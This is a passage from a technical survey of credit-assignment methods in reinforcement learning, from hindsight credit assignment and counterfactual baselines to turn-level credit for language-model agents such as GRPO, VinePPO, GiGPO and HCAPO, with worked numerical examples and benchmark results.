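Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Retrospection*, wrote their own version of synthetic returns on top of PPO. It failed to solve their tasks in the time allowed with the original sigmoid gate, so they used a softmax gate, which worked better, in their comparisons. They also omitted the baseline $b$ because the current state in their tasks revealed the reward, and with $b$ the model could have predicted the reward without using any earlier state.

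The tests used tasks with one to four keys, separated by waiting periods of 85 steps. Synthetic returns, TVT and RUDDER all solved the one-key task, but their performance collapsed as more keys became necessary. The developers of a competing method ran these tests with a modified version of synthetic returns, so the results don't establish how well the original would have done.

A short calculation suggests why several keys are hard for an additive model. Suppose the agent picks up each of $n$ keys independently with probability $p$, and earns 10 points only if it has them all. The best-fitting contribution of one key is the difference it makes to the average reward:

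$$c=10\,p^{\,n-1}$$

At $p=0.1$, this is 10 points with one key, 1 with two and 0.01 with four. Each key is essential, but early in training it looks almost worthless because the agent nearly always lacks another.

Sun and colleagues' method, ConSpec, instead compares successful episodes with failed ones. It learns a set of prototypes, patterns that match some state in every success but none in failures, and rewards the agent for reaching a matching state. Every success includes every key, so ConSpec can identify the first key however many others there are. ConSpec learned the four-key task quickly, and it also learned the task with only three prototypes.

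By default, ConSpec pays for a match whenever it is the strongest within three steps on either side. An agent that returned to a matching state every four steps could therefore collect the reward repeatedly, as in the key example. The researchers also tested a version that pays only for changes in the match score $\hat s_i$ of each prototype:

$$\tilde r_t=\lambda R_{\text{task}}\sum_i\big(\gamma\,\hat s_{i,t}-\hat s_{i,t-1}\big)$$

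Here $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $R_{\text{task}}$ is the typical size of the task's reward. This is potential-based shaping, so leaving a matching state cancels the reward for entering it. As in the first section, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. This version also learned the multi-key tasks quickly, so in these experiments ConSpec didn't need a reward that the agent could collect repeatedly.

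Zheng and colleagues reweight the real rewards instead of adding a new one. Their method gives each later reward a weight between 0 and 1, based on the state where the agent acted, the state where the reward arrived and the time between them. It estimates an action's advantage from the weighted sum. After each policy update, the method collects new episodes and adjusts the weights according to whether the update improved the ordinary return. In Key-to-Door, it learned to connect the key with the door faster than every competitor except a version with weights set by hand. Wrong weights can still push the policy in the wrong direction, but the method keeps correcting them using the ordinary return.

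## Asking afterwards which action mattered: hindsight and counterfactual credit

Harutyunyan and colleagues derive the weights for later rewards from probability theory, whereas Zheng and colleagues find them by trial and error. After an outcome occurs, Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, hindsight credit assignment (HCA), estimates how likely the agent is to have taken each action available earlier, given that outcome. An action gets credit if this estimate is higher than the probability the policy gave it.

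### The hindsight distribution

Suppose the agent was in state $s$ and reached state $s'$ after $k$ steps. The hindsight distribution is the probability that its first action was $a$, given where it ended up:

$$h_k(a\mid s,s')=P_\pi(a_0=a\mid s_0=s,\;s_k=s')$$

In Key-to-Door, the policy takes the key with probability 0.1. The door opens only for an agent with the key, so once the door is open, the hindsight probability of having taken the key is 1.

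By Bayes' rule, $h_k(a\mid s,s')$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the probability of reaching $s'$ after action $a$, divided by the overall probability of reaching $s'$. Dividing both sides by the policy gives

$$\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P_\pi(s_k=s'\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a)}{P_\pi(s_k=s'\mid s_0=s)}$$

This hindsight ratio measures how much more likely the outcome becomes if the agent chooses $a$ instead of following its policy. It is 1 for an irrelevant action, above 1 for an action that helps bring the outcome about, and below 1 for one that hinders it.

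The agent draws its actions at random from the policy, so comparing actions within one state resembles a randomized experiment. This helps with the window from the previous section, which agents tend to pass after taking the key. If the state records whether the agent has the key, HCA compares only agents that already have it. Passing the window doesn't change their chance of opening the door, so the ratio for that action is 1.

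The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ adds up future rewards, each weighted by the probability of reaching it after action $a$. Bayes' rule lets us replace that probability with the ordinary probability under the policy, multiplied by the hindsight ratio:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\Big]$$

The average now runs over all episodes that start in $s$, whatever the agent did first. A single episode can therefore update the values of every action, including those the agent didn't take. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage:

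$$A^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)-r^\pi(s)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\Big(\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big)r_k\Big]$$

Here $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. In Key-to-Door, the door opens in 8% of episodes and the ratio for taking the key is 1/0.1 = 10. The door therefore adds 10 × 0.08 × 5 = 4 points to the value of taking the key and 9 × 0.08 × 5 = 3.6 to its advantage. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0 and the advantage is −0.4, as in the first section.

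The agent is equally likely to reach an apple with or without the key, so the ratio for an apple is 1 and its reward drops out of the advantage, however much the apple total varies. This works only if the description of the later state leaves out the key, a condition that proved very important.

The agent learns $h$ by training a classifier to predict the action taken in an earlier state from that state and a later one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than modelling the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. They also give a version that doesn't depend on the number of steps between the two states.

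Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) trains a policy that takes a goal as input, and relabels failed episodes with goals the agent happened to achieve. An agent that reaches the door without the key has failed to open it, but the episode can still teach it how to reach the door. Despite the similar name, HCA keeps the original task and uses the hindsight distribution only to assign credit.

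### Conditioning on the return

The classifier can also condition on the whole return $Z$ instead of a later state. It then only needs to process one number about the future. The advantage becomes an average over episodes that begin with action $a$:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h_z(a\mid s,Z)}\Big)Z\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The ratio is now inverted. If the agent takes the key and there are no apples, a return of 5 gives (1 − 0.1/1) × 5 = 4.5. This happens with probability 0.8, so the average is 3.6, which is the correct advantage.

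The formula gives the wrong advantage when the action is leaving the key. Its proof requires that the action could lead to every possible return, but an agent without the key can never earn the door's 5 points. The agent's return is always 0, so the formula gives an advantage of 0 instead of −0.4.

The error grows if we add a constant 20 apples. Leaving the key always returns 20, and the hindsight probability of having left it is 0.90/0.92. The formula therefore gives leaving the key an advantage of +1.6, and the average policy update falls from 0.36 to 0.18. By the same calculation, with more than 45 apples the average update would teach the agent to leave the key, even though the hindsight distribution is exact. If the apple total varies, the two actions share more of their possible returns and the bias shrinks.

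### Three diagnostic tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard policy gradient on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs for each result.

The shortcut task is a chain of states in which one action jumps to the rewarding end and the other moves one step along. The agent loses a point at each step. When the policy rarely takes the shortcut, an ordinary method has few examples for estimating its value. HCA can also learn about the shortcut from episodes in which the agent took the long way, because they reach the same final state. The state-conditioned version adjusted its policy faster than the baseline, and its estimates of the shortcut's advantage were more accurate when the agent seldom used it.

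In the delayed-effect task, the first choice determines whether the final state brings a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look identical. Bootstrapping from those states failed. Using full returns worked, but less well as the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards. State-conditioned HCA performed best under the noise. Return-conditioned HCA did about as well as the baseline, because it first had to learn how the noise affected the return.

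State-conditioned HCA also learned this task when it bootstrapped from the identical middle states, even though an exact hindsight ratio there would be 1 and give no information about the first choice. The researchers attribute this to the classifier adapting faster than the policy, which created a mismatch that happened to push the policy in the right direction.

The third task, an ambiguous bandit, has no delay. Each of the two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes leads to the other action's state, and the two states' reward distributions overlap. Both versions of HCA beat the baseline when the agent could see which state it had reached. When the researchers hid the state, the state-conditioned version no longer had useful information, but the return-conditioned version still beat the baseline.

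### From small tasks to Atari

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) applied state-conditioned HCA with neural networks to Atari games. A straightforward implementation hardly learned. The policy couldn't improve until the classifier had learned something useful, and the classifier's correct outputs changed with every policy update.

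Negative returns caused a worse failure. Suppose there are two actions, and an untrained classifier ignores the future state and assigns the first action a probability of 0.6. The policy's actual probability is 0.5. With a return $G$, the update to the policy's preference for the first action is proportional to

$$G\,(h-\pi)$$

If $G$ is positive, the policy moves to 0.6 and stops. If $G$ is negative, it moves away from 0.6, which widens the gap and makes the next update larger. Unless the classifier adjusts to the changed policy, the policy eventually stops choosing the first action. An exact classifier would have given 0.5 and caused no update.

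Alipov and colleagues made three changes:

- They built the current policy into the classifier, so the network only had to learn how the later state changed the probabilities. An untrained classifier then starts close to giving no credit, and it adjusts automatically when the policy changes.
- They replaced each reward with the temporal-difference error $\delta_k$, a form of potential-based shaping. These errors average zero when the value estimate is accurate, so returns don't stay negative.
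- In one variant, they limited the hindsight probability of an action to three times its policy probability. This prevented a collapse on the game Breakout but reduced performance on some other games.

The researchers compared the result with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, on 32 games with three runs each. HCA, with or without the limit, did better on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other two, it didn't improve on random play.

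In Carnival, a shooting-gallery game, HCA learned to hit a partly hidden windmill that A2C usually ignored. But its classifier gave most of the credit to recent actions and almost none to actions beyond a certain number of steps back. Such credit is nearly the same as an ordinary advantage that stops after a fixed number of steps. On StarGunner, a five-step cutoff did just as well as HCA. On BeamRider, HCA beat all four cutoffs the researchers tried, so it had learned something more useful than recency in that game.

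Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, tested HCA separately from the problem of learning its classifier. With an exact hindsight distribution, HCA beat the baseline on all his small tasks. With a learned one, it had trouble keeping up with the changing policy, and extra data from a different policy could make it worse. Building the policy into the classifier, as Alipov and colleagues had done, helped, as did specifying which parts of the state could causally affect the outcome.

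### Hindsight-DICE and unstable ratios

Dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If an action has a policy probability of 0.001, overestimating its hindsight probability by 0.001 can double the ratio in the state-conditioned formula. The return-conditioned version divides by the learned hindsight probability, so it becomes unstable when that estimate is close to zero.

In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) tried to stabilize the return-conditioned version. They trained one network to predict the distribution of returns and another to estimate a correction factor, then multiplied the two outputs to get the ratio. In the main experiments both outputs lay between 0 and 1, so the ratio couldn't exceed 1.

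Hindsight-DICE was tested on grid worlds, a lunar lander and simulated robots, with all rewards withheld until the end of the episode. It usually learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO, direct ratios, or direct ratios clipped at 1. On two of the robot tasks, it did about as well as PPO and the clipped ratios. Each result is an average of only three runs.

The researchers also published ratios from one grid position, where moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The table shows the return multiplied by one minus each ratio, as in the advantage formula.

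| Action | Return | Direct ratio | Resulting credit | Hindsight-DICE ratio | Resulting credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the fire | −100 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Right, to the diamond | −100 | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Left, into the fire | 69 | 0.013 | +68 | 0.015 | +68 |
| Right, to the diamond | 69 | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | +68 |

After a return of −100, the direct ratio gives negative credit to the move into the fire and positive credit to the move to the diamond. Hindsight-DICE gives both moves equal negative credit. When the ratio can't exceed 1, an action can't get positive credit for making a bad return less likely. After a return of 69, the direct ratio wrongly gives the move to the diamond negative credit, while Hindsight-DICE gives both moves equal positive credit.

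At this position, Hindsight-DICE therefore hardly distinguishes between the actions and gives each one most of the episode's return. Velu and colleagues attribute the method's success to ratios that vary less than the direct ones but follow the same trends. These four values suggest that much of the benefit may come from stability alone, although they cover only one position at the end of training. The method also lost almost no performance when the researchers updated its extra networks far less often than the policy, which is surprising if it depends on tracking the policy closely.

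Velu and colleagues expect the method to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, because the classifier needs varied returns to learn from. Many tasks for language-model agents have this kind of reward.

### Separating skill from luck

Knowing how an episode ended doesn't reveal how much of the result was luck. Zhang raises this objection to HCAPO, a hindsight method for language models covered in the next section. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem by using later information in the baseline. In its example, a girl plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. A standard policy gradient would reinforce her mistakes. Once the baseline accounts for the teammate's skill, the win is no longer surprising, so her own actions should get little credit.

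Let $\Phi_t$ be information from later in the episode. The method subtracts the return expected given that information:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)\Big]$$

In Key-to-Door, $\Phi_t$ could be the number of apples the agent later collects. If it collects 25 instead of the usual 20, the baseline rises from 20.4 to 25.4, and the five lucky apples no longer affect the update for the key.

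The later information must be independent of the action, given the current state. If $\Phi_t$ also included whether the door opened, the baseline would predict the return exactly, every update would be zero, and the agent would never learn to take the key. Mesnard and colleagues proved that, when the independence condition holds, the gradient is unbiased and the squared difference between return and baseline is on average no larger than with an ordinary value function.

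They also give a version for information that does depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a\mid s)/P(a\mid s,\Phi)$, which removes the bias but can add variance. HCA can be derived from this more general formula.

A designer can choose $\Phi_t$ by hand, for example by including the weather or an opponent's hidden cards. The agent can also learn $\Phi_t$, as long as training prevents $\Phi_t$ from encoding the action. Otherwise, the baseline can hide part of the action's real effect.

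### When the future state reveals too much

An agent needs a detailed description of the state to act well, but that detail can make hindsight credit inaccurate. In Key-to-Door, the agent's state in the apple room shows whether it holds the key. Whenever the agent collects an apple, the classifier can therefore infer from the state whether it took the key, and HCA treats that choice as relevant to the apple.

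In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues identified this problem and proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified HCA gives exactly the same updates as an ordinary Monte Carlo policy gradient. The classifier can then recover every past action, so the ratio is $1/\pi$ for the action the agent took and zero for all others, and every past action gets credit for every later reward.

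Their remedy, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on a rewarding outcome $u'$ instead of the full state. The outcome can be the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that produced it. The contribution of an action is

$$w(s,a,u')=\frac{P_\pi(a\mid s,u')}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

For taking the key, it is 9 when the outcome is the door's reward and 0 when the outcome is an apple. The next table shows the resulting updates for the key decision with exactly 20 apples, under the logistic policy from the first section.

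| Episode | Probability | HCA with the full state | COCOA with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 0.08 | +22.5 | +4.5 |
| Takes the key, does not open the door | 0.02 | +18 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0.90 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.36 | +0.36 |

The HCA updates are the same as the raw-return updates in the first section. HCA and COCOA updates are both correct on average, but COCOA avoids most of the noise. Subtracting an ordinary baseline works about as well as COCOA when the number of apples is fixed. When the number of apples has a variance of 25, the variance of the baseline's updates rises from about 1.2 to 3.5, while COCOA's stays at about 1.5.

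Meulemans and colleagues proved that COCOA is unbiased if the contributions are exact and the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. In a simplified setting, they also proved that variance falls as the outcome contains less information about earlier actions, which makes the reward alone the best choice of outcome.

They tested this with 30 random seeds in a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between the key and the door. With exact contributions, COCOA learned to collect the treasure behind the door almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values. HCA did barely better than the Monte Carlo gradient. When neural networks had to learn the contributions or values, COCOA still learned from fewer episodes than the other methods. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance to the door increased, while all the others got worse.

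COCOA has trouble when different objects give the same reward. Suppose each apple is also worth 5 points. Episodes with the key then contain an average of 20.8 rewards of 5, compared with 20.08 for the policy as a whole, so each of these rewards has a ratio of only 1.036. The advantage still averages 3.6, but the classifier has to detect a very small difference. In an experiment with this kind of overlap, the reward-based version did noticeably worse, while the version that learned to recognize the objects was robust.

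The classifier also needs examples of rewards, which are scarce in the tasks where credit assignment is hardest. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* cites the need for a learned model as a drawback of both COCOA and the method of Mesnard and colleagues. In small environments, it uses counts instead of a learned model.

### Can the agent exploit hindsight credit?

With an exact hindsight distribution, HCA and COCOA change only the estimate of the policy gradient. The agent still maximizes its original reward, so it can't gain anything by repeating an action with a high ratio. The return-conditioned version can be biased even with an exact distribution, as the apple example showed, but it doesn't add reward either.

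This protection depends on how training uses the credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* lists COCOA among the methods whose credits don't add up to the return. That is harmless when the credits are used to estimate a gradient, but if a designer used them as rewards, the agent might be able to collect them repeatedly, as with synthetic returns.

Errors in a learned classifier can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the door is welded shut, the agent collects 20 apples, and the classifier wrongly estimates that collecting an apple raises the probability that the agent took the key from 0.1 to 0.12. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.2, so the apples give taking the key a false advantage of 20 × (1.2 − 1) = 4 points, more than the true advantage of 3.6 when the door worked.

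If the classifier's output stays fixed, this error is limited, because the policy moves towards taking the key with probability 0.12, where the ratio returns to 1. Building the policy into the classifier speeds up learning, but it removes this limit and can make a persistent error more harmful, because the same learned error keeps the hindsight probability above the policy's probability as the policy changes.

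Training the classifier on the actions the agent actually took corrects the error. Higher rewards don't change the correct answer, so training doesn't favour an error that raises the reward. If taking the key has no effect on the apples, new episodes will move the estimate back towards the policy's probability. But the data must come from a policy close to the current one, and, as with RUDDER and synthetic returns, the agent must still try both actions.

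The classifier's error can mislead the policy, but the false credit multiplies rewards that the agent actually receives, so it can't sustain behavior that earns none. If the agent spent the whole episode picking up the key and never reached the apples, there would be no apple rewards to multiply and the false credit would disappear. In versions that bootstrap, the false credit also multiplies estimated future values, so it can last until the value function adjusts.

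The failures that Alipov and colleagues observed fit this pattern. On Breakout and Demon Attack, the classifier was confidently wrong about which actions mattered. They suspect it had learned to recognize where the player's paddle or cannon ended up, which is easy to predict from the actions, instead of what produced the reward. On Breakout the policy collapsed without the limit on hindsight probabilities, and on Demon Attack it scored below A2C.

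## Turn-level credit computed from the final outcome in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a complete response, usually ending in a tool call such as a search, click or shell command, and the environment returns a result. According to Zhang, an attempt at a task takes between 10 and more than 100 turns and routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The only feedback is usually a single score at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

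Research on this problem has grown quickly. Zhang counts 69 papers between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a way of dividing credit for an outcome among actions and 13 supply a closely related signal. Among the 56 papers, 21 deal with reasoning within a single answer, 31 wholly or partly with agents, and 4 with groups of agents. Zhang classifies them by the unit that receives credit, such as a token or a turn, and by the method that computes it. This section covers methods that need only the final outcome or the known correct answer, and the next covers methods in which a judge or a trained model scores each turn.

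### GRPO gives every token the same advantage

The usual starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the section on traces introduced. It compares an attempt's score $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores in a group of attempts at the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token that the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$.

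If an agent makes four attempts to buy a particular lamp on a shopping site, and attempts A and B succeed while C and D fail, the mean and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5. A and B therefore get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1. In attempt A, the agent opened the wrong lamp, went back and then opened the right one. Every token in that attempt gets +1, including the tool call that opened the wrong lamp. In attempt D, a good search query gets −1 because the agent later bought the wrong lamp.

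Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured how often a step's contribution did not match the attempt's final outcome early in training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. About 65% of the steps in successful attempts made no real progress, while 22% of the steps in failed attempts made real progress.

These errors are mostly noise, because a useless action turns up about as often in failures as in comparable successes, so its advantages tend to cancel over many attempts. With a success-or-failure score, GRPO's average update for each task still points in the direction of the true policy gradient, before the algorithm clips updates or weights them by length. GRPO also adds no intermediate signal, so the agent can exploit only the final check. But without an intermediate signal, the agent learns slowly. When all four attempts fail, every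 advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

### Restarting from the middle of an attempt

The most direct way to value a turn is to replay what follows it. *VinePPO*, a method for mathematical reasoning, does this as follows:

1. It stops at an intermediate point $s_t$ and feeds the text so far back into the model.
2. It lets the current policy finish the task $K$ times.
3. It averages the $K$ final scores to estimate the value $\hat V(s_t)$.
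4. It credits a step with the change in this value, $\hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$.

If six of eight continuations from just before a tool call succeed, but only two of eight from just after it do, the call gets a credit of −0.5, even if the original attempt succeeded.

This is the Monte Carlo estimate from the first section, applied at every step. It keeps the main guarantee that the value estimates are unbiased for the current policy. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that the method consistently beat PPO and critic-free baselines on several mathematical reasoning tasks, and that PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking candidate steps.

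Estimating a turn's credit by sampling continuations from it is harder with agents, because feeding text back into a model doesn't undo a purchase or restore a deleted file, so the environment has to be reset as well. Sampling eight continuations from each of 64 turns, each covering half the task on average, takes as much computation as about 256 full attempts. The estimates are still rough with that many samples. When the chance of success is one half, the difference between two eight-sample averages has a standard error of 0.25.

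Several related methods reduce this computation or apply the idea differently. *CARL* (2025) describes TreeRPO and TreeRL, which branch at intermediate steps and compare the branches. *CARL* itself proposes rewarding only the actions taken in states that decide the outcome. *Watch Every Step!* (2024) applies sampled continuations to agents, using a frozen model to finish each attempt. It defines a step's reward as the average outcome after the step, without subtracting the average before it.

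That subtraction matters if an algorithm adds up the credits. VinePPO's differences add up to the final score minus the estimated value of the starting point, so the agent can't gain by revisiting a promising state. If each step were credited with its full average outcome instead of the difference, an agent that stayed for 20 turns in a state with an 80% chance of success would collect 16 points. VinePPO also corrects its estimates as training proceeds, because each update samples new continuations from the current policy.

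### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO, introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), compares what the agent did there each time. As *State2State* (2026) points out, this requires no extra continuations. The method works in five steps:

1. It samples a group of attempts and computes each attempt's GRPO advantage, $A^E$.
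2. It finds states that occur more than once, whether in different attempts or in the same one.
3. It gives each action from such a state the discounted final score $\lambda^{n}R$, where $n$ is the number of turns left.
4. It normalizes these scores among the actions from that state, which gives the step advantage $A^S$.
5. It adds the two advantages, with a weight $\omega$ on the second:

$$A=A^E+\omega A^S$$

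Suppose all four lamp attempts reach the same results page. Opening the right lamp leads to success two turns later. In attempt A, the agent opens the wrong lamp four turns before the end. In attempt C, it goes to the next page and runs out of turns, and in attempt D, it opens the wrong lamp and buys it. The table shows the step advantages with $\lambda=0.95$.

| Action at the results page | Result | GRPO | GiGPO's step term | Graph-based term |
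|---|---|---|---|---|
| A opens the wrong lamp | Success | +1 | +0.68 | −0.29 |
| A opens the right lamp | Success | +1 | +0.88 | +1.35 |
| B opens the right lamp | Success | +1 | +0.88 | +1.35 |
| C goes to the next page | Failure | −1 | −1.22 | −1.05 |
| D opens the wrong lamp | Failure | −1 | −1.22 | −0.29 |

GiGPO still gives attempt A positive credit for opening the wrong lamp, because that attempt succeeded. Only the average over attempts A and D, −0.27, shows that the action was a poor choice.

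The last column comes from GraphGPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, which merges all the attempts into one map of states and the moves between them. It then finds the shortest known distance $d(s)$ from each state to success. A move to state $s'$ with cost $c$ earns

$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+c}$$

Here $\omega$ is a discount for distance, set to 0.95 in the table, and $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success, set to 1. A state with no known path to success counts as one step further from success than the most distant state that has one. The method normalizes these rewards across moves from the same state. Opening the wrong lamp now gets the same mildly negative credit in both attempts, because the map shows that the agent could still go back. In attempt D, the blame falls on buying the lamp.

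GiGPO is based on the Monte Carlo policy gradient with a baseline. Credit still comes from the true outcome, and the group average is the baseline for the state. If two states look the same but differ in some important way, the baseline is less accurate and the update noisier, but the agent has no new reward to collect. However, normalization can make a small difference count as much as a large one. If two attempts succeed from the same state, one in three more turns and the other in four, the formula gives them step advantages of +1 and −1. It therefore penalizes the extra turn as much as it penalizes failure in a group of one success and one failure.

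GraphGPO replaces the outcome with a distance to the goal. Cheng and colleagues prove that actions leading closer to the goal get higher credit if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the shortest known path may have worked only by luck. Suppose one tool finishes the task immediately but works only one time in ten, while a slower route always works in three turns. After a single success with the unreliable tool, the map places the state where it is available one step from the goal, so the agent gets more credit for going there than for taking the safe route. Merging states that only look alike can also create a path that no attempt could follow. The agent gets no extra credit for going round a loop, because the method compares moves within each state and doesn't add up their rewards. GraphGPO also keeps the whole-attempt advantage, which reduces the credit for a false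 shortcut when attempts that take it fail.

Exact matches are rare when states consist of long, varied text. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (ProxMO; Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weighted average of returns as the baseline. It compares the states that different attempts reached at the same turn and gives more weight to those with similar wording. An action's step advantage is its discounted return minus that average. *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) instead groups observations whose text is at least 85% similar. Both methods can treat different circumstances as similar because the wording is similar. For example, a page that lists the right lamp in the wrong colour may differ from the correct page by one word.

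Fang and colleagues tested ProxMO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, the success rates, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| WebShop | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

ProxMO also strengthens the signal from rare successes and weakens the signal from rare failures. With the published settings, this adjustment changes an advantage by at most 2.3%, but Fang and colleagues found that removing it lowered performance in every ALFWorld category. Such a large effect from such a small adjustment suggests that some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

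### Critics that estimate values once per turn

A turn-level critic applies generalized advantage estimation, from the section on traces, to turns instead of tokens. ArCHer, an early example from 2024, learned values for whole turns and used them to update the policy token by token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, simplify the arrangement. The state is everything up to the model's next response, and the action is the whole response. With a reward $r$ only at the end, the temporal-difference errors are

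$$\delta_n=\gamma\hat V(s_{n+1})-\hat V(s_n)\ \text{ before the last turn},\qquad \delta_N=r-\hat V(s_N)$$

Generalized advantage estimation combines these errors into one advantage per response. The delay is much shorter when measured in turns instead of tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, an error 20 turns later keeps 36% of its weight. With 2,000 tokens per turn, a token-level calculation would place that error 40,000 steps later, and its weight would be almost zero.

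Li and colleagues also argue that turns are easier for a critic to learn from. Within a response, each state adds one token to the previous one, but between responses a block of tool output arrives at once, so a token-level critic has to fit both kinds of change. In their experiments on WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, GRPO often collapsed suddenly, especially when models wrote long chains of reasoning. PPO was more stable.

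Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate values at both levels. The method works as follows:

1. One network reads the conversation. One output predicts the value of the turn before the response begins, and another predicts a value before each token of the response.
2. The method computes an advantage $A_k^{\text{turn}}$ for response $k$ and an advantage $A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}$ for each of its tokens.
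3. It subtracts the response's average token advantage from each token advantage.
4. It adds what is left, scaled by $\alpha$, to the turn advantage:

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A^{\text{tok}}}_k\big)$$

The average credit for a response therefore equals its turn advantage, while individual tokens can get more or less.

Credit within a response depends entirely on the critic, and the final outcome affects the token adjustment only by training the critic. Chen and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 at the token level, so each token's advantage is the later return minus the value the critic predicts before that token. The return is the same for every token in the response, so it cancels when the method subtracts the average advantage. Each token's adjustment is therefore the response's average predicted value minus the value predicted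 before that token.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, 76.0% of WebShop tasks and 52.2% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text environment for scientific experiments. It outperformed GRPO, GiGPO, token-level PPO and Turn-PPO on these three benchmarks and on Sokoban. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a two-layer critic did better than a 28-layer one and cut the median time spent on the critic by about 90%. On ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, Chen and colleagues measured variation by sampling responses from the same trained model with three random seeds, so their error bars don't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

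Turn-level critics have the same guarantees and weaknesses as ordinary critics. They add no reward, but if a critic overestimates the value of a kind of web page, the agent will get credit for going there until the returns from such visits correct the estimate. The overrated side room in the section on traces is an example of the same problem.

### Asking the model in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the hindsight ratio $h/\pi$ from the previous section. Instead of training a classifier to estimate the hindsight probability $h$, their method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself:

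1. It runs a group of attempts and computes their GRPO advantages.
2. For each turn, it adds a successful final state to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds the action it took. The score $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, apart from a temperature setting.
3. It divides this score by the average score of all the turns in the attempt, and limits the result to a fixed range.
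4. It multiplies the discounted final score by this ratio.
5. It normalizes the products across the group and adds them, with a weight, to the GRPO advantages. In successful attempts, it replaces negative hindsight terms with zero.

The ratio in step 3 is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac1T\sum_{k}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

HCAPO compares different actions with each other, whereas the classical ratio compares the probability of one action with and without knowledge of the outcome. Routine actions therefore score highly in HCAPO simply because they are easy to predict.

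Suppose an attempt has two turns. The first is a routine command with a probability of 0.99 whether or not the model is given the outcome. The second is a decisive choice whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model is told that the attempt succeeded. The classical ratios are 1 and 1.6, so the decisive choice correctly gets more credit. HCAPO's ratios are 1.11 and 0.89, which favor the routine command instead.

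Tan and colleagues justify the substitute by saying that $\pi$ is intractable because there are so many possible sentences. But a language model can compute the probability of any sentence it has written, and PPO-style updates already use these probabilities. The proof that hindsight credit gives the correct advantage doesn't carry over to HCAPO's ratio. *GraphHCA* (2026) proposes a different, closed-form estimate of the hindsight distribution.

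The method also can't find good turns in failed attempts. When the final score is 0, multiplying it by any ratio still gives 0.

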